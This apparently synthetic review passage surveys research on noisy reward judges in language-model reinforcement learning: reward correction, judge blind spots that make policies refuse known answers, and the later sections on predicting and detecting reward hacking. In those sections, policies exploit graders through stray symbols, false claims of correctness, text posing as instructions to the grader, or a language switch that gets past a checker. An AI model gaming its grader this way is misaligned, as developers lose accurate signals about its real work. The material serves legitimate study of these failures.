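The Llama result matters because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. Training with entirely random rewards, which have a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen much of the benchmark. If so, experiments with Qwen on that benchmark may overstate how much error training can tolerate.

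### Why an error rate is not enough

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with model-based judges. Each judge read a program and a test, and predicted whether the program would pass. The policy was again Qwen3 8B:

| Source of the reward | Runs | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 |

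The smaller judge gave a much worse result, but the comparison doesn't show why. Each judge was used in only one run, so some of the difference could be chance. The judges also differed in the number and pattern of their errors.

The published error measurements don't settle the question either, because the team measured each judge on answers from the policy it was training. Both judges accepted more than 90% of right answers, but the smaller one had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the answers it accepted were wrong. Precision depends on how often the policy is right as well as on the judge. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the judge in the running example would have a precision of 96% when 90% of the answers are right, but only 56% when 30% are right. The smaller judge's lower precision could therefore be partly a result of the poor policy it trained.

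Testing both judges on the same set of answers would separate the judge's effect from the policy's. A developer could then add random errors to real test results at the smaller judge's measured rates and train another model on them. If that model did much better than 0.704, the pattern of the judge's errors would be the likely cause of the difference.

Even random errors can have the same overall rate and give different training signals. In the main experiment, one random decision flipped a whole group. In another version, one random decision determined whether all the passes in a group became failures, and a separate one determined whether all the failures became passes. With a 20% chance for each decision, both versions have a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate of 20%, but they affect the signal differently:

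| | Signal intact | Signal reversed | Signal erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per group | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Two decisions per group | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The average signal is 0.6 times the clean signal in both versions, but its variance is half as large in the version with two decisions. That version also can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm, because swapping their rates leaves the table unchanged.

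Model-based judges can harm training more than their error rates suggest. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. Random errors at that level should only slow learning, so these errors were probably not random.

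### Correcting the reward

A developer who has estimated a judge's error rates from labels can try to remove their effect from the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues adapted a formula from work on mislabelled data:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-(1-q_0)}{J}$$

For the judge in the running example, an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 1.17, and a rejected one gets −0.3/0.6, or −0.5. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

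The correction does less within a group than this suggests. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift in the formula and leaves only the division by J, which multiplies every advantage by the same number, here 1.67. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel that multiplication too. For the original GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had.

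In versions that only subtract the mean, the correction increases the rewards relative to the KL penalty. Multiplying the penalty by J instead should have nearly the same effect, since the overall scale of an update makes little difference with common optimisers. The correction can't separate the wrong accepted answers in a group from the right ones.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two small policies and two existing reward models as judges. To measure the judges' errors, they set aside 20% of the training problems and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. One judge, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of the wrong answers but rejected 39% of the correct ones.

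With the version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points across the four combinations of policy and judge. On programming problems, with one judge, it added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other.

These gains should be treated with caution because each result comes from a single run. In a test with artificial noise, one model scored 71.0% when trained with the correction and 65.7% when trained on error-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also prevent overfitting, but it aims only to recover the error-free signal, so the higher score may instead reflect variation between runs.

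The training also left out GRPO's usual clipping. In a short test, a standard form of clipping raised the uncorrected score from 51.3% to 57.0%, nearly as much as the correction did alone (58.0%). Using both gave 61.0%, so the correction may still help when training includes clipping. The changed numbers in the altered answers may also be easier for a judge to detect than the policy's own mistakes, so the judge's false-positive rate in training could be higher than the estimate.

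Gupta and Joshi report similar results from Cai and colleagues, whose correction needs only the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. The correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial errors that depended on an answer's format, but corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

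Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a case where such a correction didn't help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer keys contained the model's own wrong answers. When every key was wrong, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys.

An earlier study put the loss at no more than 5 points, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the keys counted as wrong in that study were right. When half of the keys were wrong, Cai's correction and four other modified algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3 points lower than training on correct keys did.

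The correction failed because the errors were not random. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is negative. The rewards on the other questions are sound. A correction based on one overall error rate treats both kinds of question alike, so it can't reverse the training signal where the key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked.

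## How a judge's blind spot spreads to the trained model

The wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment affected individual questions, but a judge can also err on a whole kind of question, for instance by rejecting right answers about one subject. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that a model trained by such a judge can stop answering that kind of question altogether, even when it knew the answers before and never saw those questions in training.

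They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering paid only when the policy was right more than half the time. Each run used GRPO on 750 questions from one of three public collections (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) and ended with a test on about 750 others. Across 814 runs, the reward came from several sources:

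- an answer key
- five open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, which judged each answer without seeing the right one
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, also without the right answer
- one of the open judges, Qwen3.5-9B, with the right answer in its prompt
- artificial judges whose errors Yue and Vance placed by hand
- the policy's own most common answer before training

### Why a lenient judge gets a stricter cut

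Each open judge gave a probability that an answer was right and accepted it if the probability was above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the judges accepted between 18% and 55% of the wrong answers to PopQA questions. Training on these verdicts rewards wrong answers, which gives the policy little incentive to answer "I don't know". After training with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, Llama answered "I don't know" to only 1% of new questions and gave wrong answers to 18%, compared with 11% wrong after training with the answer key. Telling the judge to accept only answers it was certain of barely changed its verdicts, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold.

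Some cuts were chosen so that the judge would accept a set share of the untrained policy's answers, such as 50% or 35%. At the "key-matched" cut, the judge accepts as many answers as are correct according to the answer key. The table shows results for the Qwen judge with Llama as the policy. The score counts 100 for a right answer, 50 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The last column gives the share of known capitals of former states that Llama refused to name after training.

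| Cut (probability) | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Llama's wrong answers after training | Llama's score | Capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.50) | 13% | 49% | 0.38 | 18% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Key-matched (0.80) | 26% | 18% | 0.56 | 6% | 81.0 | 42% |
| 50% (0.94) | 42% | 6% | 0.52 | 2% | 74.3 | 88% |
| 35% (0.98) | 56% | 2% | 0.42 | 0.4% | 69.0 | 98% |

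A developer would have good reason to choose the key-matched cut, which has the highest Youden's J and reduced Llama's wrong answers to a third while barely lowering its score. But Llama had already lost 42% of the capitals at that cut. J would predict the outcome if the errors were random, but it does not reflect this loss.

At the strictest cut, the judge accepted only 37% of all answers. Since 83% of Llama's answers were right before training, any judge that strict would have to reject more than half of the right ones, so this judge's blind spot lies in which right answers it rejects rather than how many.

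### Eleven rejected answers

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those correct answers at its strictest cutoff. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because the probability it gave that answer, 0.96, was just below the cutoff.

To test what Llama had learned from this, Yue and Vance listed 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of them in the training data. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states, including the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, but for only 1% of the present-day ones. With three other judges at the same cut, Llama refused 89% to 94% of the former-state capitals. The Qwen policy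 refused 53% to 82%, depending on the judge.

Only part of this is due to which answers the judges rejected. Yue and Vance also tried using the answer key but rejecting right answers at random, until Llama said "I don't know" about as often overall. Llama then refused 54% of the former-state capitals, so strictness alone could account for about half of the 98%. The key-matched cut gives a cleaner comparison, because Llama lost only 5% of the capitals there with random rejections, compared with 42% with the Qwen judge. But the result at that cut was unstable. Losses ranged from 10% to 68% across five runs with the Qwen judge, and two of the four judges led to losses of only 3% and 7%.

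Training also exaggerated the judge's tendencies, so that Llama either answered or refused most of a category. At the strictest cut, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former-state capitals and 46% of those about present-day capitals. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% and 5%, respectively. At the key-matched cut, the same judge rejected 44% of the former-state answers, but Llama refused only 7%.

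### Changing only twelve verdicts

These results show that strict judges are correlated with lost capitals, but a judge might reject answers that the policy would have lost anyway. Yue and Vance ruled this out by replacing the judge with a fixed list of its rejections on the training questions. They then changed the list only for the 12 former-state capitals that the policy could name, and kept the rest of the reward the same.

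| Rejections copied from | Policy | None of the 12 rejected | 4 rejected | 8 rejected | All 12 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge, 35% cut | Llama | 31% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| Mistral judge, 35% cut | Qwen | 15% | 41% | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen judge, key-matched cut | Llama | 5% | not tested | not tested | 90% |

The figures are the shares of unseen questions about former-state capitals that the policy refused to answer. Only the 12 verdicts differed, so they must have caused the change. General strictness can't explain it, because in the key-matched test Llama answered "I don't know" to only 8% of ordinary test questions when the list accepted the 12 answers and 6% when it rejected them.

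Each figure averages only two or three runs. When none of the 12 were rejected at the strictest cut, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other refused 54%. The key-matched test is more convincing because its three runs with the answers accepted (0%, 1% and 13%) differ widely from the three with the answers rejected (79%, 93% and 100%).

Tests with other artificial judges showed that, to teach a policy to refuse only questions about the capitals of former states, a judge has to reject right answers to those questions and also accept right answers to similar ones. Some judges rejected many right answers but none about capitals. The policies trained with them said "I don't know" to about two-thirds of ordinary questions but to at most 2% of those about former-state capitals. Another judge rejected right answers regardless of subject, including most of those about present-day capitals.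 Llama, trained with that judge, refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals and 60% of those about present-day ones.

The reward for "I don't know" explains why the policy stops answering instead of trying something else. Suppose that, partway through training, six of Llama's eight replies about Austria-Hungary are "Vienna" and two are "I don't know". If the judge rejects "Vienna", the mean reward is 0.125. After division by the standard deviation, each "I don't know" has an advantage of about +1.7 and each "Vienna" about −0.6. In any group that contains only rejected answers and abstentions, abstaining has a positive advantage if it earns more than a rejected answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They studied answers that really were wrong, but the arithmetic is the same for right answers that a judge rejects.

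The same verdicts would do less harm in a data filter than in reinforcement learning. When a filter wrongly rejects a right answer, it only withholds an example, whereas reinforcement learning penalises the answer, as *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) points out in a study of code.

### Answers the policy still has

Llama could still name the capitals after training. Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know", and then any other refusal, while the trained policy wrote its reply, until it gave an answer. Across the four judges at the strictest cut, Llama's forced answers were right for 95% of the former-state capitals it had refused to name, and the Qwen policy's for 90%. Most were the same answers as before training.

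This makes repair easier, since the developer would have to restore only the model's tendency to answer. It helps users less, because they see "I don't know" and have no reason to suspect that the model has the answer.

The model does not always keep its knowledge through training. In four runs with the answer key on NQ-open, the Qwen policy ended up saying "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, those policies were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

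### Errors on single answers

Judge errors without a visible pattern had far less effect on new questions. A lenient judge rewards some wrong answers, and the policy mostly learns them as answers to those particular questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, about 9% as large.

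Yue and Vance made the same comparison for other kinds of error, dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| Error in the reward | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers by a fixed rule with no visible pattern | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| A strict judge's own rejections of right answers | 17% to 27% |
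| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting most right answers to certain types of question | 77% to 87% |

The policy can carry a judge's error over to new questions if the error is tied to a recurring feature, such as a long answer or a question about a former state, but not if the judge just happened to accept a particular wrong date. Four errors on the same subject in a calibration set may therefore do more damage on new questions than ten scattered ones.

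The judge's knowledge of individual answers didn't carry over to the trained policy either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with its untrained version, which answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least. Both abstained on the same share of questions. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained version. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, a difference that chance could explain. These better-informed judges did add about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

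### What averages, panels and escalation miss

Overall accuracy would not have revealed the lost capitals. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions asked for a former state's capital that Llama knew, so withholding all 11 would lower its score by about 0.7 points. The abstention rate would not have revealed them either, because the strict judges changed which answers the policies withheld but had little effect on how many. Across the three question collections, policies trained by strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections.

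An average can hide a weak category in other tests of judges too. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a judge passed an overall test on 485 tasks but matched the expected preference in only 58 of 154 verdicts on precise instruction-following.

A panel didn't solve the problem, because judges share this kind of error. In Kohli's tests, when one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. The panel, a majority vote of five judges set to accept 35% of answers, rejected 11 of the 12 capitals that the Qwen policy knew and 10 of the 12 that the Llama policy knew. The Qwen policy then refused 85% of the unseen capitals, and the Llama policy refused 95%.

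The panel did separate right answers from wrong ones better than its members, so it could have used a looser cut. If the cut had been loosened until the panel accepted as many wrong answers as single judges do at their 50% cuts, the panel would have rejected only two and four of the 12. Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with that version. Even four rejections might be too many for Llama, since four were enough to remove 85% of the capitals in the twelve-verdict experiment at the strictest cut.

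Sending uncertain verdicts to a person would have caught most of the damaging ones, but the person would have had many answers to check. The Qwen judge rejected two of Llama's 12 capitals at the default cut and 11 at the strictest, so it gave nine of them a probability between 0.50 and 0.98 of being right. If a person had corrected those nine verdicts, two rejections would have remained, and every policy in the study whose judge rejected two or fewer lost at most 12% of the capitals. But about 43% of all Llama's answers fell in the same range, and the person would have had to check them all.

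### How many labels each category needs

A calibration set can reveal a blind spot only if it contains enough items of the kind the judge gets wrong. Only 12 of the 750 answers (1.6%) were right answers about former states, so a random sample of 200 labelled answers would include about three. If the judge rejected all three, that would be weak evidence of a blind spot, because at the strictest cut it rejected 56% of all right answers and would reject three randomly chosen ones about 18% of the time.

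On the longer list of states, the Qwen judge at the strictest cut rejected 87% of Llama's right answers about former states. By a standard sample-size calculation, it would take about 17 such answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from the overall 56% at the 5% significance level. A random sample would need about 1,060 labels to contain that many, which is more than the whole training set.

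Labelling by category needs far fewer labels, but the developer doesn't know in advance which category is the weak one. Checking 20 categories requires a stricter significance level to avoid false alarms, which raises the number of right answers needed in each category to about 33. If 83% of answers are right, the developer has to label about 40 answers per category, or roughly 800 in total.

The key-matched cut is harder, and there the choice of comparison matters more than the number of labels:

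| Cut | Judge's rejection rate for former-state capitals | Comparison | Right answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 87% | 56% of all right answers | 17 |
| Key-matched | 30% | 26% of all right answers | 970 |
| Key-matched | 30% | 5% of present-day capitals | 35 of each kind |

At the key-matched cut, the judge rejected right answers about former states only slightly more often than right answers in general, a difference too small for any realistic calibration set to show. Yet Llama later refused to answer 42% of the questions about those states' capitals. Only a comparison with similar questions, here those about present-day capitals, would reveal the problem with a reasonable number of labels.

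If the training set is fixed, the developer can avoid most of this sampling by labelling the training answers, because the policy learns from the judge's verdicts on those answers. Labelling Llama's answers to all 17 training questions about former states would have shown that the judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers at the strictest cut and 6 at the key-matched cut.

Yue and Vance suggest an audit that needs no labels. Before training, the developer collects the answers that the policy gives in at least 31 of 32 attempts and counts how many the judge rejects in each category. In their data, about nine-tenths of these answers were right, but the judges rejected 39% to 46% of them overall and 75% of those about former states. The method takes little work, which makes it useful as a first audit, but it can't cover subjects on which the policy is unsure.

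Both checks depend on how the developer divides up the questions. Yue and Vance compared ten types of PopQA question for Llama. The "capital" type had the fewest rejections, because most of its training questions were about familiar countries. But on new questions, many of them about little-known places and former entities, it had the largest loss beyond that caused by random rejections. Shen and colleagues extend their estimation method to give each category its own error rates, but someone still has to choose the categories.

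The labels also need checking. On NQ-open, the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate review counted as right, usually because it listed too few acceptable wordings. These false rejections occurred in all kinds of questions, and Llama learned to answer "I don't know" to 70% of new questions.

### Rewarding the policy's own majority answer

A judge may not need to know individual answers if that knowledge hardly carries over to new questions. Yue and Vance tested this by sampling 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 samples gave the same answer, it became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

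This "own vote" needs no judge, and it did nearly as well as the real answer key. Averaged over both policies and all three question collections, its score was 0.2 points lower, with a 95% interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 higher. The PopQA results show what it protects and what it still loses:

| Source of the reward | Llama's score | Llama's capitals refused | Qwen's score | Qwen's capitals refused |
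|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – | 65.3 | – |
| Own vote | 82.9 | 11% | 71.2 | 9% |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% | 71.4 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% | 72.8 | 0% |
| Qwen judge with the right answer | 85.9 | 0% | 72.6 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, 35% cut | 69.0 | 98% | 66.9 | 82% |

With their own vote, the models still lost about one in ten former-state capitals, and one Llama run lost 32%. Requiring all 32 answers to agree raised the average losses to 24% for Qwen and 59% for Llama. A developer who has reference answers or can afford a much stronger judge should probably use those instead.

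The method also has trouble with an overconfident policy. On TriviaQA, the Qwen policy's answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 agreed. The limit of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the score was 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Raising the limit to 27 closed the gap, but choosing the limit requires human labels. With 100 labels, the estimate of the right level for this policy could be anywhere from 15 to 31.

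Agreement between a model's own answers can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more certain to win. Newer models may be worse in this respect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

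Training on a model's own majority answers can also go well at first and then collapse as the policy learns to exploit its own labels, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Yue and Vance avoided this feedback loop by fixing the answers before training began, and none of their 18 main runs collapsed.

Another option is to leave "I don't know" out of training. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to answer correctly, then withheld answers whose score on a separate confidence measure fell below a threshold. When both withheld the same share of answers, these models made fewer errors on average than models trained to abstain. A developer who noticed the system withholding too many answers about former states could lower the threshold without retraining.

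### How far the result extends

The lost capitals depended on a reward for abstaining, since Llama earned half a point every time it answered "I don't know". In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic without this easy source of reward, and rejecting right answers in a particular format only delayed learning. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, one policy got around it by switching to Chinese, and the other by adding repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Egashira and colleagues expect progress in a subject to stall if the checker rejects every answer in it, because no such workaround is then possible.

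The judges that caused the losses were also small. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, neither policy lost a known capital in six runs. But knowing the answers did not make a strict judge safe. When Yue and Vance gave the Qwen judge the right answers and kept the 35% cut, Llama refused about 73% of the former-state capitals. Three smaller policies also picked up their judges' rejections, though more weakly than the two main ones. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a policy as large as those that leading developers train.

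Yue and Vance built the list of former states after noticing that judges rejected such answers, so they already knew it was a bad case. They found a second bad case in questions of the form "In what country is X?". They tested policies on new questions of this kind that Llama had been sure of and had answered correctly. Policies trained by judges at the strictest cut refused 83% of these questions, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. At the key-matched cut, however, the judges did no more damage on these questions than random rejections.

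Both cases involve short factual questions from PopQA. Yue and Vance also looked for blind spots in judges of answers to open-ended requests, some harmless and some harmful, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't cluster by category, so they had no blind spot to test.

False rejections do cluster in at least one other setting. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. In the records they analysed, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they were tested on for a task. One program rejected all nine valid solutions to a banking task because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup. Yin and colleagues didn't train agents with these programs, so it is unknown whether an agent that earned some reward for giving up would learn to avoid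 similar tasks.

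## Predicting and detecting exploitation of a judge

The policies in the last section lost knowledge because their judges rejected right answers. If a judge instead accepts a certain kind of bad answer, the policy can learn to produce that kind of answer for the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. A judge may have many such weaknesses, and a developer who wants to fix them before training needs to know which one the policy will find first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that two measurements made before training can predict this, at least for small models.

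The judges tested by Lyu and colleagues compared answers to mathematics problems with the right answer. Some judges accepted answers that contained no mathematics, such as stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims to be correct and text disguised as an instruction to the grader. Lyu and colleagues took 14 such patterns from earlier studies.

### Exposure

A policy can learn a pattern from rewards only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge sometimes accepts it. Exposure multiplies the two rates. With $N$ answers per training step, the expected number of rewards per step is

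$$\text{exposure} = N \times s \times f$$

where $s$ is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. Here are two imaginary patterns in a run with 256 answers per step:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers | 3% | 1% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 60% | 90% |
| Rewards per step | 4.6 | 2.3 |

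The policy will probably learn to exploit flaw A before flaw B, because it gets twice as many rewards from A. An audit of the judge alone would still rank B as the more serious flaw.

Lyu and colleagues measured the false-positive rates by giving each judge an example of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. They measured how often the policy produces each pattern by sampling 4,000 answers from it. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 answers probably has an exposure below 0.2, even if the judge always accepts it.

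### Which pattern the policy exploits first

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these rates across three versions of the policy so that each pattern appeared once at each rate.

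Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs with seven judges, including three control runs without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker that had no effect on the reward supplied the true verdicts. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that followed it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two checks in a row.

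Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. This is how often each measure identified the pattern that the policy exploited first:

| Measure | Correct in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 |

The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs, each from a new starting policy, provide a cleaner test. Each policy had two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues chose the patterns so that exposure predicted one and one of exposure's two factors predicted the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure predicted correctly in all six runs.

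The false-positive rate alone separated patterns that the policy exploited from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. A developer who can't sample the policy can therefore identify most of the dangerous patterns, but can't reliably predict the order in which the policy will find them.

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. In the main runs, exploitation of a pattern began after it had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time before exploitation begins. Lyu and colleagues' fitted formula predicts that exploitation of pattern A would begin around step 58, with a wide 90% range of about step 30 to step 110.

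### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No pattern took hold on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times, even at an exposure of 9.4.

Much of the difference arises because GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group. In the first ten steps, the judges that proved exploitable accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. When a judge accepts two answers in a group of eight, each gets an advantage of about +1.6, compared with +0.7 when it accepts five. A bad answer that the judge accepts therefore changes the policy more than twice as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

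Because rejected answers get a negative advantage, a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Pattern A's acceptance rate of 60% is far above the average for hard problems but slightly below the average for easy ones. On easy problems, training would therefore make A rarer, although it still earns 4.6 rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that takes this into account, where $p$ is the judge's overall pass rate:

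$$s \times \frac{f-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

For hard problems, this gives 0.030 for A and 0.018 for B, the same order as exposure. For easy problems, it gives −0.003 for A and +0.005 for B, which reverses the order. The score raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, so it looks like the better choice when prompts vary in difficulty, although it was not part of the main planned tests. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, which may account for some of the difference.

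Avoiding hard prompts would be a costly remedy, because they are the ones on which the policy has most to learn.

### The more accurate judge was easier to exploit

One comparison used two judges: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned as a judge. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the original. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

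Both judges trained the same starting policies, so the difference came from their false-positive rates. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The accuracy test could hardly detect these false positives, because the patterns almost never appear among ordinary answers.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar conflict. Model-based judges were more accurate than rule-based checkers on fixed tests but easier to exploit in training. The paper recommends judges that classify an answer over judges that write out an assessment. xVerify, a classifying judge in Lyu and colleagues' study, supports that advice. It accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. xVerify was also slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned judge, so high accuracy doesn't make a judge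 exploitable, though it isn't evidence that the judge is safe either.

### Fixing one flaw at a time

A developer might respond to an audit by blocking the most dangerous pattern with a rule. Lyu and colleagues tested this in four repeated runs. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy exploited another one instead, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none.

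Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the policy starts exploiting a first pattern. In six runs the policy later exploited a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. If most of a group used pattern A, the group's average acceptance rate would approach A's rate of 60%, and only a pattern with a higher rate, such as B, could still become more common. A developer should therefore fix B as well if the policy ever produces it.

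The main limitation of the study is that it planted the patterns. None of the three control runs led to exploitation. At the policy's natural rate, all 14 patterns together would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge had accepted every one, and collecting 234 rewards would have taken more than 8,000 steps. The results therefore concern which flaw a policy exploits when it already produces several patterns fairly often, not how often exploitation arises without planting. Larger batches and longer runs would give rare patterns more chances, and larger policies may find patterns that nobody has listed.

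Newer judges resist most of these patterns, but not always all of them. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, so the team didn't train a policy against it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected nearly all the patterns, but it accepted one on 85% of problems, and the policy learned to exploit that pattern.

### Splitting a score into quality and bias

To catch a pattern that an audit missed, a developer has to monitor the training run. This is difficult because the judge's score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the score as a sum:

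$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Reward hacking occurs when the bias term grows while true quality stalls or falls. In ordinary training the developer sees only the sum of the two, so Wang and colleagues built a training environment with a bias of known size. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second copy checks for one irrelevant feature and adds 0.5 if it finds it. If that feature is self-praise, an answer with a rubric score of 0.5 that praises itself would get 1.0 and beat a plain answer with a rubric score of 0.8.

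The first judge's score is used as a proxy for true quality, but it includes that judge's own bias and noise. In a sample from 24 training steps, it differed from two authors' scores by an average of 0.095, which is small compared with the added bonus of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested four features: certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each one on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. They dated its start to the first step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Because "clearly" and "common" are matters of judgment, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most frequent result, with the full range:

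| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Start of reward hacking | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

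The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in bad ones. Self-praise mostly accompanied bad answers, so the quality score discouraged it, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Wang and colleagues suspect that reward hacking didn't occur in two of the settings because the policy produced the feature too rarely. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' results, but six dated runs can't separate the effect of rarity from that of the odds ratio.

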